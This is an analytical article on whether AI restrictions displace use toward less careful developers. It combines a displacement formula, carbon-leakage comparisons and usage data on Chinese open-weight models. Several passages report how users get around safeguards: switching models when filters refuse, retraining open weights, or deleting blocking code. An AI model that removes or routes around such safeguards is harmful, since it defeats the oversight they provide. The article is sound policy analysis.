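# Displacement of AI capability toward less careful developers and jurisdictions

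## What displacement means and why it is raised against AI restrictions

In AI policy, displacement is the part of a restricted activity that moves to another developer or country because of the restriction. It matters because many proposals for making AI safer restrict access, as when a company declines to release a model or a government limits who may use it. If the people who wanted the model then get something similar from a less careful developer, the restriction may achieve little or even do harm.

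A case from July 2026 shows displacement on a small scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff first tried to use leading commercial models to reconstruct the agent's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days.

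Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but other people came close to using it as one. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters on fears that American guardrails would push customers toward Chinese rivals. They quoted Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, who said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage".

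### Restrictions, safeguards and kinds of release

A restriction is a law, order, company policy or licence term that limits who may build, release or use an AI capability. Examples include the filters that stopped Hugging Face, the licence conditions on Meta's downloadable Llama models, and a company's refusal to serve a particular customer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded comparison of AI companies, reports that the American developer Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. A restriction is also unilateral restraint when a developer or country adopts it without a matching commitment from its competitors.

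Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour of a model, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks, and testing before release. A refusal that a developer considers a safeguard is also a restriction on the person who wanted an answer, so an argument about displacement can count against safeguards as well as outright bans.

How far a developer can enforce its safeguards depends on how it distributes the model. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine what the model produces, and then run and modify the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can retrain such a model on harmful examples or delete the code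 that blocks harmful requests. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it, and it cannot recall copies already in circulation. Open weights also let poorly funded groups adapt models they could never have trained, and let users keep sensitive data on their own systems. Hugging Face valued this last benefit, since neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

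Limited release falls between these two forms of distribution. It means giving a model only to vetted users, for a time or permanently. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), only selected government and technology partners received it, so that companies running critical infrastructure could find and patch their vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a similar trusted access programme, which admitted Hugging Face within a week of the company's disclosure.

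Limited release makes sense only if delay prevents harm by keeping a dangerous capability from unvetted users for longer. Even if the capability eventually spreads, a few months can be useful because defenders can spend them repairing systems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this interval for cyberattacks as a period when those with access to the strongest closed systems can act before the same capabilities might become available without the same safeguards.

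Displacement threatens this value. If unvetted users can get an equivalent model elsewhere on the day a careful developer refuses them access, the delay is zero. If the substitute is weaker, the delay is shorter but not zero. GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. That was good enough for reading an attack log, but not necessarily for everything the filters are meant to prevent.

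### The objection in five premises

People usually state the objection as "if we hold back, someone worse will do it anyway." They make it most forcefully against unilateral restraint. That sentence contains five separate claims.

1. The restriction binds mainly careful actors.
2. The activity moves instead of stopping.
3. The restriction causes the move.
4. The destination is less careful than the origin.
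5. The added harm at the destination outweighs the harm that the restriction avoids.

All five have to hold to conclude that a restriction does more harm than good. Any one can fail while the others hold, and they call for different kinds of evidence, so each has to be tested separately. Figures on which models people use can show that activity moved but not why. A laboratory test can show that one model has weaker safeguards than another, but it can't establish that any user switched between them.

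Whether a restriction binds mainly careful actors depends largely on its form. Voluntary restraint does so almost by definition, because a policy that a cautious company adopts for itself binds only that company. A law that covers everyone who sells in a market may instead constrain careless firms most, because careful ones already do most of what it requires. Government orders can fall anywhere in between. The US Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, applied to the company with the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

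The displacement rate is the share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping, and it could be anything from none to all. Some users wait, some make do with a weaker model from the same company, and some drop the project. Hugging Face had an urgent task and the machines to run a large model, so its whole task moved. It is harder to know whether dangerous users move at the same rate as ordinary ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that many people lack the skill or the incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. A restriction might therefore push a large share of ordinary users elsewhere and still stop many casual wrongdoers, or it might inconvenience thousands of honest people without stopping a determined attacker. Evidence about ordinary users is far easier to collect, but it is a poor guide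 to how dangerous users behave.

It is easy to assume that a restriction caused users to switch models, because the timing often fits. But Soni and Singh reported that Chinese open-weight models were gaining users in Silicon Valley because they nearly matched the leading American models at coding and agentic work and cost less. Counting people who would have switched for the price anyway inflates the displacement rate. The cause is unusually clear in Hugging Face's case, since the staff tried the commercial models first and switched only when the filters stopped them. Even so, the company later recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, partly to protect their data, so next time it may well start with its own model whatever the filters do.

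The remaining step, comparing harms, can defeat the objection even when everything before it is true. The work that moved to GLM-5.2 in July was defensive, and doing it on a less restricted model harmed nobody. The American providers lost some business, which may also matter strategically but did not harm public safety. The same filters also turned away attackers, though nobody outside the providers knows how many. In its simplest form, the comparison multiplies the displacement rate by the relative risk, which is how many times more harm a unit of activity is expected to cause at its new place. Displacement cancels the benefit of a restriction when the product equals one.

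Even a sound case against a restriction leaves open what should replace it. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that the guardrails were creating a competitive opening for Chinese firms but that simply removing them was the wrong answer. He wanted the companies to give some users stronger capabilities than others. OpenAI did roughly this when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme.

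### Four channels

Activity can move in several ways, and a restriction that closes off one may leave the others open.

The quickest channel of displacement, and the easiest to observe, is users switching to another model. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist behind the online-course company Coursera, gives an example in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked two coding agents, one running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the team's own open-source software for security holes. One stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Switching like this is easy, and users can switch back just as easily if the filters improve.

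When a company withholds a product from a market, everyone there loses access at once, including people who never triggered a safety filter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest systems. Rather than try to sort its users by nationality, Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 came back on July 1. A company facing a costly rule in one country can similarly adapt its product, delay it there, or not offer it there at all.

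Restrictions can cause research to relocate. If a country forbids a type of experiment, such as training models above a certain size, a company with offices abroad could run the experiment there, or the researchers could resign and join a foreign laboratory. Relocation is slow because families and equipment take time to move, but it is also hard to undo because researchers take their knowledge with them. The clearest precedents come from biomedical research, not AI.

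A restriction on one developer can help its rivals gain ground even if no particular user or researcher moves, because customers, investors and governments change their expectations. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The launch itself cannot have been displacement, since no company trains a model of that size overnight, but the shutdown may have brought Z.ai more attention and money. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the rise in Z.ai's shares as a sign that "the market immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created". Investors can be wrong, however, and a higher share price improves a model only if the company turns it into computing power and staff. Restrictions can also help rivals more slowly, through governments. Countries that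 see Washington cut off access to the best American models have a reason to build their own or find a supplier less likely to do the same.

### Measuring "less careful"

The claim that activity moves to a less careful developer often goes unexamined because the best-known destinations are Chinese companies that publish their weights, and "Chinese", "open" and "unsafe" are easily conflated. These are separate properties: the strength of safeguards is measured by how a model or company performs on a test, and open weights are a method of distribution. A company's nationality doesn't determine whether it publishes its weights or whether its safeguards are weak.

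The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies from several countries on the same 37 indicators. Its panel of seven experts gave failing grades to three of nine companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. American firms took the four highest places, so country of origin has some relevance in this sample, but the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished ahead of xAI. The index covers whistleblower protection and published safety plans as well as model behaviour, so a company could do badly on it and still ship a model that is hard to misuse.

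Openness varies within countries too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the Chinese company Baidu pursued a closed strategy before it began releasing the weights of some of its leading models. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025. Developers can also take precautions before publishing weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai at first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. This was a careful step in the ordinary sense of the word, but a temporary one, because Z.ai could not enforce any limits on the use of the weights once they were public.

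A fair test has to separate how strong a model's safeguards are at release from how easily users can remove them. CAISI described the strength of GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed. They allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison, but GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to jailbreaking (prompts written to get around safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. CAISI also said that users who run any open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they were at release.

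A usable claim that one developer is less careful than another names the harm, the test and the model used for comparison. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, reports that when Moonshot's model was directed to write exploits and attack a simulated corporate network, its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. That finding supports calling Kimi K3's safeguards weak against offensive hacking, but it is not evidence of how the model handles questions about pathogens or how careful Moonshot is in general.

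## How much displacement it takes to cancel a restriction

Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on both the displacement rate and the relative risk, so it can reduce harm even if it drives half its users elsewhere, or increase harm even if it drives away only a tenth. People who argue about displacement often give neither figure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, argues that severe limits on access, with no governed alternative, would probably push demand toward providers outside Western regulation. That may well be right, but it shows only that the displacement rate is above zero.

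### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction ends Q units of activity on a careful developer's model. A unit can be a request, a user or a month of use, as long as it stays the same throughout the calculation. If each unit has an expected harm of r, ending all of them avoids an expected harm of Qr.

Some of the activity then reappears elsewhere. Call the displacement rate L, so that LQ units reappear, and call the relative risk k, so that each of those units now carries a harm of kr instead of r. The harm at the new place is LQ × kr. The net change is the harm added there minus the harm avoided at the old place:

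LQkr − Qr = Qr(Lk − 1)

Q and r are both positive, so harm falls if Lk is below 1 and rises if Lk is above 1. The table shows three cases for 1,000 units of activity that each caused one unit of harm before the restriction.

| Displacement rate (L) | Relative risk (k) | Lk | Harm before | Harm after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 600 | 40% of the benefit remains |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No benefit remains |
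| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Harm from this activity doubles |

Solving Lk = 1 for L gives a threshold of 1/k. The restriction's benefit is cancelled when half the activity moves to a place twice as risky, or when a tenth moves to a place ten times as risky. If the new place is just as risky, even complete displacement only returns harm to its original level. Two people can therefore agree on how much activity moved and still disagree on whether the restriction helped, because one thinks k is 2 and the other thinks it is 10.

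A single average for L works only if dangerous users move as readily as harmless ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 users, and ten of them are attackers who cause all the harm. After a restriction, 300 of the harmless users and nine of the attackers find another model. About 31% of the users have moved, but 90% of the harmful activity has. If attackers do 1.2 times as much damage with the new model, the product is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the restriction has made things slightly worse. Using the overall 31% instead gives 0.37, which wrongly suggests that the restriction succeeded. If most of the attackers were casual and gave up, the overall figure would understate the restriction's benefit. Where groups differ this much, the safe method is to apply the formula to each group and add up the results.

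### What to leave out of the displacement rate

L should include only activity that moved because of the restriction. Suppose a restriction cuts off 1,000 people who would otherwise have kept using a closed model, and over the next three months an open-weight model gains 700 users. If 400 of them came from other services because the open-weight model was cheaper, and would have come anyway, and another 100 had never used AI before, then only 200 came because of the restriction, and L is 0.2. With a relative risk of 3, the product is 0.6. Counting all 700 new users would put L at 0.7 and the product at 2.1, which would wrongly imply that harm had more than doubled.

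The same care applies to Q. People who would soon have left the closed model anyway belong in neither number, since the restriction did not change what they did. Growth is especially easy to mistake for displacement with AI, because total use is rising so quickly that most popular models gain users after any given date, regardless of what happened that day.

Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to model releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model adds minimal net risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But the framework also says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already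 available.

This reasoning is sound for a single decision but can mislead when many developers use it at once. Imagine two companies that offer equally capable and equally unsafe models. If either withdraws its model alone, nearly all its users can move to the other, so each company can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve almost nothing. But if both withdraw, those users may have nowhere to go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a similar problem, in which successive releases each add an acceptable amount of risk but the total becomes substantial. L therefore depends partly on how many developers a restriction covers, and a figure measured under unilateral restraint is a poor guide to L under a joint rule.

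### The condition in time

The formula suits existing activity. Limited release usually concerns a capability that hardly anyone has yet, so the important measure is how long vetted defenders have the capability before a version without effective safeguards becomes public.

Suppose defenders get a model on April 1, and another developer will publish a comparable one without effective safeguards on October 1. Every customer the first developer turns away in the meantime switches to an older open-weight model. The displacement rate among those customers is 100%, but defenders still have a six-month window because nobody has obtained the new capability any sooner. Displacement shortens the window only if the restriction leads the other developer to publish earlier, for instance because the customers' fees pay for its next training run. If it publishes on September 1 instead, defenders lose one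 of the six months. A restriction can also lengthen the window, since it makes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder for developers who can't get access.

Defenders also have to use the time a restriction gives them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before any public release of the model. A hospital with no security staff might fix nothing in the same months.

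Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a defender has protection in place before capable adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone:

d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)t))

Here d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t is the length of the head start in years. A rate of 4 per year means an average wait of three months. The fraction d/(d + s) is the chance that defenders finish first with no time limit, and the part in brackets lowers it because the developer releases the model at time t.

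In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the head start lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is about 11%, and an endless head start would barely improve it. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months and adversaries a little over a year, so a one-year head start gives defenders a chance of about 70%. If the restriction led adversaries to find a substitute twice as fast, that chance would fall to about 56%, but most of the head start's value would remain. All these rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

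Commey's main point is that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one another way. A state agency may be able to steal the weights or build its own model, while a small company's defenders may have to wait. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, the restriction gives adversaries a temporary advantage. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model deprives defenders of a tool without changing that state's abilities. Qr(Lk − 1) omits this loss because it counts the harm an activity causes but not the harm it prevents, so the loss needs its own term.

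Opportunistic attackers, by contrast, often have no substitute and would gain nearly the full benefit of a public release. They are the main reason that a restriction can still be worthwhile when sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model permanently behind the developer's own service or some other gate was best in 25% of the combinations where adversaries found substitutes slowly and 13% of those where they found them quickly. That share rose from 2.5% in the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse to 38% in those with the most. These shares are not probabilities, and they shifted a great deal when Commey changed the input ranges. They do show that the speed of substitution is one of several considerations, and often not the largest.

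Landolt and colleagues ask how long a head start defenders should get. In their model, a laboratory chooses a release date, and then a defender races to patch software flaws while an adversary races to exploit them. The defender needs more time because patches must be tested and then reach users. Giving both sides the same better AI model therefore made attacks more frequent without helping defenders much, while keeping the adversary one model generation behind reduced attacks. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

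The exact figure of 168 days deserves little weight. It drops to 12 weeks if the two sides compete over one vulnerability instead of two, it depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves, and the success rates for each step came from a panel of five AI-simulated experts. More importantly for displacement, the adversary in their model cannot get the new capability from anyone else, so the laboratory alone chooses the closing date. In reality, an open-weight substitute could arrive before 168 days have passed. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber tasks by four to seven months, and 168 days falls within that range.

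### Carbon leakage

Economists studied the same problem in climate policy long before anyone raised it about AI. If some countries make their factories pay for carbon dioxide emissions and others don't, production may fall in the first group and grow in the second. The resulting increase in emissions in the second group is called carbon leakage. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so each extra tonne abroad cancels a tonne of reductions at home.

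Markusen (1975), in *International externalities and optimal tax structures*, modelled two trading countries whose production harms each other and worked out the best taxes for one of them. If a government had only one kind of tax to deal with several problems, the best choice typically depended on which goods the country imported and exported. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, found that when one country cuts its emissions alone, total emissions at best fall by less than that country's cut, and at worst they rise. Hoel (1993), in *Should a Carbon Tax Be Differentiated Across Sectors?*, found that cooperating countries should tax carbon equally in all industries if they can put tariffs on all traded goods. Without tariffs, they should set lower carbon taxes for carbon-intensive industries that face foreign competition.

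*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) compares predictions using the leakage ratio, the increase in emissions outside the group of countries with a climate policy divided by the reduction inside it. Both are measured against a scenario without the policy, so the ratio leaves out growth that would have happened anyway. For production that moves, the ratio equals Lk. If half of the steel output lost at home reappears at foreign mills that emit twice as much per tonne, emissions abroad rise by as much as they fell at home, and the ratio is 100%. The ratio also includes an effect that Lk leaves out. When some countries use less coal and oil, world prices fall, and other countries burn more even if no factory moves.

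Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage, the share of a policy's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, from 25 modelling studies. For policies without a carbon charge on imports, leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%, so about 86% of the benefit remained on average. Leakage above 100% was possible in theory but far outside the range of the estimates.

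Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, found leakage as high as 130%, meaning that each 100 tonnes of emissions cut in industrialised countries would add 130 tonnes elsewhere, so global emissions would rise. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, traced such high figures to Babiker's assumptions in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). He assumed that a few large firms compete strategically, that their costs per unit fall as they produce more, and that buyers regard one firm's steel as identical to another's. Under those conditions, a small rise in costs at home can send customers abroad, which lowers foreign producers' costs further. The IPCC noted that other researchers thought real-world conditions made this outcome unlikely.

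### Why measured leakage has often been smaller than predicted

The European Union has run a carbon market since 2005, requiring factories and power stations to have allowances for their emissions, so economists can check the predictions against what happened. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the market led regulated manufacturers to cut emissions by 14% to 16%, and found no evidence that they had outsourced emissions to unregulated firms. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed carbon markets around the world. The models it covered predicted leakage of between −8% and 90%, with a mean of 27%. It also pooled three studies of observed international trade and found no statistically significant effect.

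Part of the explanation is that the policy was weaker than the ones in the models. In the carbon market's early years, the EU gave vulnerable industries many free allowances, so they had little reason to move and less reason to cut their emissions. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, while emissions from the more strictly regulated energy sector fell by nearly 30%. A restriction that hardly constrains companies will cause little displacement, and that is weak evidence about how much a tighter one would cause.

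Whether a study finds leakage also depends on the period and the firms it covers. *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes* (Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean, 2025) examines French manufacturers that buy materials covered by the carbon market, such as steel and cement, whether or not the manufacturers were covered themselves. It estimates that the market raised the share of these imports coming from outside the EU from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became significant only from 2013, after the market had begun to bind, so an earlier study that ended in 2011 could easily have missed it. The leakage appeared among the regulated firms' customers, while Colmer and colleagues found none among the regulated firms. For AI, this is a reason to study what users do as well as what the restricted developer does.

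Models and measurements also cover different kinds of leakage. Many models include the effect of lower world fuel prices, which a study of particular firms can't capture. But many models also assume that investment can't cross borders, and Chen and colleagues found the clearest leakage in investment. Firms in the EU and in China's pilot carbon markets put more of their new investment in unregulated places. Existing factories mostly stayed where they were, at least during the periods studied.

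Sometimes the spillover is helpful. Companies covered by local carbon markets in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at their unregulated sites. In the models, leakage also shrank as more countries took part. One estimate put leakage from lost competitiveness at 28%, falling to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

### Where software differs from steel

A steelmaker needs more ore, energy and furnaces to replace each tonne of a foreign rival's lost output. A developer pays to train a model once, and each further copy costs almost nothing, so a single release can serve ten users or ten million. Commey describes model weights as copyable anywhere and hard to recall. Steel imports can rise gradually, by a few percentage points over a decade, as they did in France. Because models are so easy to copy, displacement may instead stay near zero while the available substitutes are too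 weak for the job, then rise sharply when a good enough one comes out, and a low past average would not help predict that rise.

The closest comparison in the carbon literature may be electricity, which moves easily along wires. Chen and colleagues found leakage through power trade between American states in both models and measurements, and estimates from two of the models they discuss exceed 40%. Babiker's assumptions also look more plausible for AI than for steel, since AI has few leading developers and their costs are mostly fixed. Whether users treat AI models as interchangeable depends on the task. Commey points out that a model that can replace another for finding software flaws may still be unable to carry out an attack on its own.

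A model that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to run. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so many people who could legally download it lack the hardware to run it. Hardware requirements therefore still limit some use, though users can avoid them by renting access from a company that has the processors.

The carbon comparison works better for the computation itself, since data centres are physical and expensive. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) uses the term "AI leakage" for companies moving abroad to avoid paying for computing allowances, and proposes giving the allowances away, as the EU did for carbon. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that taxes on data centres will push computation to places with lower taxes unless governments coordinate. Neither paper gives a measured rate of displacement.

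Late cooperation is also worth less for models than for carbon. A foreign steel mill can start cutting its emissions whenever its country joins a climate policy. But if more countries agree to restrict a model after someone has published its weights, the copies remain in circulation, and the agreement can stop only later releases.

An inspector can measure how much carbon dioxide a mill emits per tonne of steel, so economists have a reasonable idea of k and argue mostly about how much production moves. For AI misuse, both k and the amount of displacement are uncertain. Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to obtain an adequate substitute and how much harm comes from attackers who can act only because a model is public.

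## The spread of Chinese open-weight models and its causes

People who argue that restrictions cause displacement often point to the worldwide growth of Chinese open-weight models. The growth is real but hard to measure, because anyone can run a downloaded model without reporting it. Stanford HAI notes that no central source has complete data. Researchers count downloads, modified versions, and traffic through intermediaries, and each count is biased differently.

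### Downloads and modified versions

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. A year earlier, the Chinese total was 97 million.

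A download in these figures means any request to Hugging Face's servers for a model's files. Software teams run automatic tests that may fetch a model afresh each time, so a single script can produce many downloads, while a bank that fetches a model once and uses it for a million customers counts once. These errors distort comparisons between countries because automatic downloads inflate the totals of small models most, and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, is strongest in small models.

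Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and all other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, well under a third of the American total. Someone refused by Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to switch to a model that fits on a laptop, so most of the Chinese lead in downloads has little to do with displacement from the strongest closed models.

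Stanford HAI found a much narrower gap using a wider base, all Hugging Face downloads. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese open-model developers had 17.1% of these downloads and American developers had 15.8%. This period is also earlier, so it excludes most of the surge.

According to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from the Chinese trade-promotion body CCPIT, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 in its August report that year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba gives a figure above 3 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as the total for the previous six months, while CCPIT describes it as cumulative and including other platforms such as China's ModelScope.

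Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the ATOM data, which show 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. At that rate, Qwen would have reached a little under 1.2 billion by mid-August. Either downloads sped up a great deal, or Hugging Face counted kinds of models that Lambert and Brand exclude, such as those that only turn text into numbers for search.

Derivatives are modified versions of a model that people upload for others to use, usually after training it further for a particular task. Making one takes deliberate work, so a derivative is better evidence than a download that somebody chose the model. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while the European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Stanford HAI's figure of 63% for September 2025 fits this trend but is not independent confirmation,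 because it comes from the same ATOM project. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its August report. Companies that modify a model for their own use seldom have a reason to upload the result, and many uploaded derivatives have hardly any users.

### Token shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many companies through a single connection. It publishes how many tokens (short fragments of text) each model processes, which is closer to actual use than a download count. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) covers OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* summarises a CNBC investigation of traffic from American companies. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs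 Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) give weekly totals for the autumn of 2026. The reported shares for Chinese models differ widely, partly because they are shares of different totals.

| Period | Chinese share of tokens | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | All OpenRouter traffic | ARY News |
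| 2025 | 13% on average, nearly 30% at the peak | All OpenRouter traffic | ARY News |
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | Traffic from American companies | Park |
| February to mid-2026 | 30% to 46% | Traffic from American companies | Park |
| January 2026 | 72.7% | The ten most used open models only | Lambert and Brand |
| September 7–13, 2026 | 48% | All OpenRouter traffic | Yicai Global |
| November 16–22, 2026 | At least 53% | All OpenRouter traffic | Yicai Global |

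The November figure is a minimum because it counts only the six Chinese models among the nine most used. They processed about 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, and the three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. News reports usually compare those two numbers, which leaves out the 80 trillion tokens processed by less popular models. Even if all of those models were American, the Chinese total would still be larger.

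OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that go straight to the large laboratories, such as those from a company with an Anthropic contract or a person using ChatGPT. Its customers have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, so they probably care more than most about price. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the Chinese share of AI use worldwide, which is almost certainly lower. They are more useful for showing when the growth happened, though the mix of customers may have changed too.

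Counting tokens also gives great weight to cheap work that uses many of them. Business Standard (2026) reports that open models do a disproportionate amount of the work of coding assistants and autonomous agents, where one task can consume huge numbers of tokens, while closed models dominate everyday chat. American models look much stronger when measured by spending. In software implementation, the category with the most spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%, according to OpenRouter figures reported on a Chinese state website (陈, 2026).

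### What companies run

Surveys avoid the problem of automatic downloads but have other limitations. For Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. These figures count any use at all and cover open models from every country, not only China. Business Standard reports from the same survey that 51% of organisations adopting open models had put them into production, against 63% for closed models. Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software, attributes the gap to tooling rather than to the models' ability.

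Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, interviewed executives in August and found open-weight models "far from the norm" in large companies outside a few niches such as highly regulated industries. Scott Likens, PwC's global chief AI engineer, said clients constantly asked about them but he did not yet see them used at scale. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful", with spikes whenever a new Chinese model attracted attention. Spending data understate the use of free models, because a company that runs one on its own servers pays only for the hardware. Even so, these accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that half of corporate AI use has moved to Chinese models.

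Most likely, a fairly small group of cost-conscious companies and developers sends Chinese models a very large volume of text, while most large businesses are still testing them.

### The House investigation

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, said when they announced the investigation in April that decisions by Airbnb and Anysphere to build on "Chinese Communist AI models" threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

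The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, held closed-door roundtables, and consulted cybersecurity executives and leading AI developers. The House Homeland Security Committee published the joint report on November 20, 2026.

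Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash were already known to use Chinese models. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Airbnb used Qwen in its customer service tools and that its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called the model "fast and cheap". Anysphere said its Composer 2 model matched leading American systems at a lower cost, and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot AI's Kimi. A Taiwanese news report, *美國企業為省成本轉用中國AI 開放權重成主因* (葉, 2026), says DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang reported that the company had cut costs considerably by giving simpler work to Moonshot's models. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

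The committees picked companies that had already switched, so their evidence can help explain why companies switch but cannot show how many do. The joint report's first finding is that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. For example, a programmer who used Cursor's Composer 2 before the disclosure had no way of knowing that it came from a Chinese model, and would not have reported using one in a survey.

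The report attributes adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and adds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes at that price and performance. That finding does not list refusals by American models as a driver. The other findings concern the extraction of capabilities from American models, a deliberate Chinese strategy of creating dependence, and growing security risks. The report's twelve recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

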